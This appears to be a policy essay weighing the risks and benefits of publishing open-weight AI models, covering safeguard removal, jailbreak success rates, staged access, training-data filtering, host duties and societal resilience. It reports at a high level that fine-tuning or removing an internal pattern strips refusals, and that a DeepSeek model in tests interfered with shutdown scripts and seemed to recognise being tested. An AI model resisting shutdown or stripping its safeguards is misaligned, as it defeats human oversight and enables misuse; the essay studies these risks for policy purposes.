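Keeping the strongest models secret may also fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights up to December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-equipped attackers. A thief would get a model more capable than any open one, and could remove its safeguards before anyone had prepared for it. Still, a government that stole a model would have good reason not to share it, whereas a published model is available to everyone.

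Another argument is that outsiders can inspect open models. The American AI company Thinking Machines gives an example in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Researchers with access to a model's weights found that removing a single pattern from its internal calculations stopped it from refusing harmful requests. They also found that its safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. This would have been hard to learn by only sending questions to a closed model.

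Attackers can use the same discovery to learn what to remove, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that they can also study open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Instead of publishing the weights, a developer could share them with selected researchers. That would preserve much of the scientific benefit, but the developer might leave out its harshest critics.

Supporters of openness also argue that defenders need models they control. Someone investigating a cyberattack has to analyse malicious code, and a closed model's filters may mistake this for an attack. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty*, published by Cisco's security research group Talos, that such restrictions slow the response to attacks while attackers face no such limits. According to a Royal Australian Air Force summary, 76 companies and a separate 37-member alliance campaigned for Washington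 to keep open-weight AI available. They pointed to a recent cyber incident in which models on the defenders' own machines provided analysis that closed systems did not.

Companies that sell or use these tools have an interest in the outcome, and one incident can't show how often filters hinder defenders. Developers could also loosen the filters for security staff whose identities they have verified, though those staff would then depend on developers' approval.

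Cheap open models help both defenders and attackers. At the prices AISI found in July, a long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro didn't get as far as the others, but at that price a small company could test its own network repeatedly, and a criminal could try many companies.

### How well safeguards survive publication

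The main argument against publishing the weights of strong models is that people can then remove the safeguards. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT who tries to make safeguards harder to remove, says people have deliberately removed them from about 7,000 models. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, he also warns that current defences fail after a few dozen steps of *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a small set of examples.

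An attacker doesn't have to collect harmful examples to undo a model's safety training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the model itself wrote the examples that researchers used. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data. Retraining the largest models takes expensive hardware and skilled staff, which limits who can do it. But once one such team uploads its altered model, people with no special skill can use it.

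The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes a pilot test in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism assessed how willing models are to help terrorists and how useful that help would be. The results were poor across the major closed and open-weight models. Open-weight models altered to stop them refusing had almost no safeguards left.

Supporters of openness can fairly reply that closed models' safeguards fail too. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, p, then

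1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5, so p ≈ 6.7%

At that rate, a hundred attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones are not, but it shows why monitoring matters. A company that runs a closed model can notice the failed attempts and ban the user, but nobody is monitoring a private copy of an open-weight model. Safeguards caused AISI little trouble in its own tests of open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again.

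Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) measures how much a host's filters add to the model's safety. DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation, but Concordia designed and ran it, and DeepSeek could not change the findings. The testers used the model through an API, with and without filters, and compared it with its predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They also used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and adapted them during testing. These attacks lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The filters raised its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

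Shutdown interference fell from 40% to 12% with the filters on, but this result needs caution because the model often showed signs of recognising the test. It might behave differently if it took the situation to be real. The testers did not retrain the model through the API, but a determined attacker with the weights could retrain it, so the results probably understate the misuse risk of a private copy. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had also reported that a DeepSeek model with stronger safety controls than earlier versions could still disable software meant to shut it down.

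Rewriting a script in a test falls far short of escaping human control, and Concordia AI found that the model had little ability to copy itself or act secretly for long. But the result is hard to reconcile with the framework that Concordia published with Zhipu the same month. That framework leaves out loss of control because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. If a host's filters prevent 70% of a model's attempts to avoid shutdown, and people can run the published weights without those filters, that is at least some evidence that publication adds to this risk.

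Evidence of harm outside the laboratory is less precise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) links open-weight models to "many misuse incidents". Even an exact count would not show how many attackers could have used a closed model or managed without AI. Researchers use the term *marginal risk* for the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do.

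The marginal risk of a new language model also depends on what specialised software can already do. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a British institute's summary of the larger report, reports that only 3% of 375 AI tools made for biology had any safeguards. Among the best-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open source. A ban on publishing frontier language models would not affect these tools, although a strong language model might help an unskilled person use them.

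### Mistakes, pauses and many competitors

A company that runs a closed model can correct a fault for all its users at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. Many products are built on the same few open models, so one hidden fault can cause failures in many places. Users with good engineers may prefer open models because they can fix the fault themselves and refuse updates they don't want, but people who don't know which model their software contains are worse off.

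If frontier AI became dangerous enough to justify a pause, two governments could at least try to agree on one. With many independent developers, a single refusal could defeat it. Suppose that each developer has a 5% chance of publishing a disastrously dangerous model in a given year, and that they decide independently. With n developers, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

That is about 10% for two developers and 64% for twenty. In practice, developers react to one another. A public disaster might make all of them more careful, while one careless release could lead the others to lower their standards, as DeepSeek's tiers would allow.

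Having many competitors could also make the race less intense. Two rivals who each expect the winner to gain a permanent advantage have a strong reason to cut corners on safety. If everyone could obtain the same capability within months, coming first would be worth less. This would ease the pressure only if developers expected to be matched that quickly, and Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that the first developer to automate AI research might keep its lead for years. Developers who can't profit from a lead may also have less money to spend on safety.

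In *AI #179 Part 2*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that no law can both let anyone publish any open model, whatever the government decides, and deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks. He is right if the law has to work by controlling models. But a law that made laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA would lower the risk of a biological attack without restricting any model.

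In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want to study protections other than limiting the models' spread or training them to behave well. If their forecast is right, governments will need those protections whether or not they like open models. That doesn't mean developers should publish everything, since even a few months' delay gives defenders time to prepare.

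Much of this disagreement is about whether defenders can keep up with attackers who have the same tools. If they can, many owners can protect themselves and keep one another in check, but each additional owner adds to the danger if one attacker can do more damage than thousands of defenders can prevent.

Whether dispersed development would be safer probably depends on the field. AI can help software companies find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them, though many users are slow to install repairs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study which found that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. That is a good reason to be more cautious about publishing a model unusually skilled in biology than one unusually good at office work.

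### Tools that need no leading state

Developers, hosts and public services could take several precautions without waiting for a dominant government. Some would work better if many countries required them.

| Tool | Who would carry it out | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developers and outside testers | Developers who skip the tests |
| Giving defenders access first | Developers and the defenders they choose | Defenders whom nobody chooses |
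| Training that resists tampering | Developers and people who prepare training data | Models already published, and dangerous information that users supply |
| Duties on hosts | Sites that distribute models and companies that run them | Private copies, and hosts in countries without such duties |
| Hardening society against misuse | Governments, companies, public services and donors | Attacks for which no good defence exists |

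### Testing and staged access

Testers who want to know what a published model could do have to remove its safeguards first. Before releasing its open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines trained versions of them to comply with harmful requests, then tested their knowledge and skills in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These versions did about as well as existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, and none found that it would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open models allowed. The company concluded that publishing Inkling would probably add no material risk.

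Neither model was at the frontier, so this was a fairly easy decision. Comparing each release with the last one can also miss a large increase in risk that builds up through many small ones, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the difference between a model's dangerous abilities with and without its safeguards increases with its size, so testing with the safeguards on becomes more misleading as models grow.

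Tse and colleagues therefore propose treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They would consider where people might use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after retraining, and how well society could cope. A model too dangerous to publish one year could then be acceptable the next if defences had improved. The framework gives no formula for this judgement, so a developer eager to publish, such as Zhipu, which helped to write the framework, could judge its own model too leniently.

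If a model is good at finding software flaws, its developer can let defenders use it before anyone else. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that selected organisations could repair their systems. Zhipu gave security partners controlled access to GLM-5.3, then opened it to more users through an API, and published the weights last.

Thinking Machines suggests another stage before publication, in which customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access. The company sells a service of this kind, so it would benefit if others adopted the idea. It has not yet decided what evidence should be required before a model moves from one stage to the next.

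Large software companies are likely to get access before hospitals or small water utilities, which may also take longer to install fixes. Giving more organizations early access helps hospitals and utilities but makes a leak more likely. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. If one of those users leaked the weights, nobody could recall them.

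Staged access suits a company better than a decentralized network, because in a run like Covenant-72B any participant could publish the model before the tests were finished. If each participant held only part of the model, the people who put the parts together would still have to agree to wait. To adopt staged access, a collective such as Marin, which publishes saved versions of its model during training, would have to give up some openness.

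### Training that resists tampering

Publishing a model would be safer if users could not retrain it for harmful purposes. One approach, called *unlearning*, is to train the finished model to forget dangerous knowledge, but this has worked badly. Tse and colleagues describe research showing that unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it. In some cases, researchers recovered the knowledge by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

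Leaving dangerous documents out of the training data works better, because the model never learns what they contain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this can be ten times as effective at preventing harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, but it may also reduce useful abilities. Tse and colleagues cite studies that found no loss on unrelated tasks. Both can be true, since a model that knows less about dangerous viruses could be just as good at mathematics but less useful to a vaccine researcher.

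Filtering should work best where an ability depends on particular facts. Thinking Machines gives the example of biology, where a model learns many laboratory conditions and results from specific documents. Hacking may be harder to filter out, because a model that can write and repair software has already learned much of what hacking requires. Even in biology, a capable model might work out some of the missing facts, and a user could give it the missing documents.

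Filtering training data could suit collectives because they often share datasets. If the few labs that supplied most of Marin's text removed dangerous biology papers, every project that used their collections would benefit. But anyone could put the papers back, and the organisers of a competition like Teutonic's, where challengers choose their own data, would have no simple way to stop them.

Researchers are also trying to confine dangerous abilities to separate parts of a model, so that a developer could leave those parts out of the published version, or to make a model run only on chips with an authorised key. Nobody has shown that either method works at frontier scale.

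### Duties on hosts

Once a model is public, the sites that distribute it and the companies that run it have more influence over its use than its developer does. Hugging Face and GitHub can remove models altered for harmful purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to casual misuse, although a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. Sites also have trouble keeping track of altered models, because people often upload them without the original's restrictions on use.

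Hidden marks in the weights could help a site recognise where a model came from. Tse and colleagues note that people can remove them with some effort, so the marks are more useful for tracing careless copying than for catching a skilled attacker.

Companies that rent out computing power could check their customers' identities and watch for attacks. This would matter most for models too large to run at home. But strict rules, or making hosts liable for harm, could send customers with confidential work, including honest defenders, to hosts that do fewer checks.

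### Preparing for misuse

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and want to make it central. Resilience is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides it into resisting an attack, keeping essential services running during it, recovering afterwards and adapting for next time. Against cyberattacks, for example, an organisation can require a second proof of identity at login, split its network so that an intruder reaches only part of it, restore its files from offline backups, and report the incident so that others can learn from it.

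These measures would help whether a company or a decentralized network trained the attacker's model. Most are familiar from ordinary security and public health, but there is little evidence about how well they work against attackers who use AI. AI can also strengthen them. In 2025, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown software flaws, reportedly helped stop attackers from exploiting one. The winning team in a US government competition fine-tuned a model to find and repair flaws.

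Paying for all this is difficult because an organisation that improves its security bears the full cost, while others share the benefit. The UK's AI Security Institute awarded up to £4 million in grants of up to £200,000 each for protecting essential parts of society. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, pledged $25 billion to causes that include resilience. *Resilience in the age of AI* describes the foundation's plans to help organisations that can't afford strong cyber defences, and to support protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical treatments for biological emergencies. Charity can start such programmes, but public services would need steady budgets to maintain them.

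Governments could start by regulating the physical materials that attackers still need. Someone who uses a downloaded model to learn how to make a virus may still have to order DNA from a supplier. Suppliers can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Attackers could turn to the least careful supplier, so countries would have to agree on common rules. Even so, regulating identifiable companies that ship physical goods is easier than controlling copies of a file.
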